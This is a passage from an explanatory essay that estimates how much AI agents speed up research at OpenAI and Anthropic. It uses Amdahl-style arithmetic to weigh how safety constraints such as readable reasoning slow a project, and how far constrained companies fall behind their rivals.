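times faster. Speeding up 80 per cent of the work tenfold gives 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get past 5.

A capability tax therefore slows the whole project less than it slows the AI. Suppose readable reasoning makes the AI half as fast, so that it speeds up its share of the work five times instead of ten. The project then runs 2.8 times as fast as it would without AI, instead of 3.6 times, which is a slowdown of 22 per cent. If the AI was already a hundred times faster than people at its share, halving its speed would slow the project by only about 4 per cent.

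A tax that makes the AI unable to do some tasks is worse. If its share of the work falls from 80 to 70 per cent and it stays ten times faster at the tasks it can still do, the project is only 2.7 times faster. Losing an eighth of its tasks slows the project slightly more than halving its speed at all of them. So it matters a great deal whether a constraint slows a model or leaves gaps in what it can do, and a small drop in an average test score could result from either.

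The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they often don't. When experiments become easier to run, a research team may run ten times as many and make more progress than the formula allows. Even so, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in its own research, and says that compute may hold it back more as other obstacles disappear.

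### AI in AI research

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The company would have had about four times the labour of its staff alone if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but it clearly isn't yet. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

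Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that work would otherwise have taken 26 per cent of researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly, research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

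An outside estimate is higher. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

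For AI alone to make research 1.5 times faster, it would have to take over at least a third of the work. That is more than Claude's 26 per cent, but the figures are consistent because Claude also helps with work that people lead, its share may have risen between August and October, and METR's range goes down to 1.3.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also notes METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions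 to model training on its own.

OpenAI gives automation less credit, attributing the steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to AI. The companies may differ, or the difference may come from what was measured, since METR's estimate also reflects progress after pretraining. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that an extrapolation could also give a much later date.

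If the pace has doubled to 30 index points a year for outside reasons, such as cheaper chips, a tax of 5 points now causes a delay of 2 months instead of 4. The delay is longer than 2 months if a company's pace depends on how good its own models are, because a constrained company has weaker models doing its AI research.

Suppose the company accepts the constraint while progress is still running at 15 points a year. It needs about 4 months to get back to where it was, and from then on it reaches each level 4 months later than it would have. When the pace doubles, it is still 4 months behind an unconstrained rival that started level with it, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 10. If AI drives its own development, a constant tax would therefore add only a few months to a forecast, but a company that accepts the constraint when its rivals don't could fall further and further behind them in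 capability.
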